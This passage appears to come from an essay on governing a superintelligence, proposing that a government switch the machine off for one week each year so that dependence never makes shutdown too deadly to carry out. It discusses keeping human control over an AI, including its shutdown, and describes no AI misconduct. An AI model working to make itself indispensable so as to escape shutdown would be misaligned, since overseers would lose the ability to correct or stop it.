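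People would also have to remain able to live without the machine. If hospitals, farms and power stations came to depend on it, shutting it down could kill millions, so every renewal would pass. A government could run essential services for a week each year with the superintelligence switched off, as hospitals test their emergency generators by running on them. The week would be costly and unpopular, and officials would probably want to cancel it once the machine had worked well for ten years.
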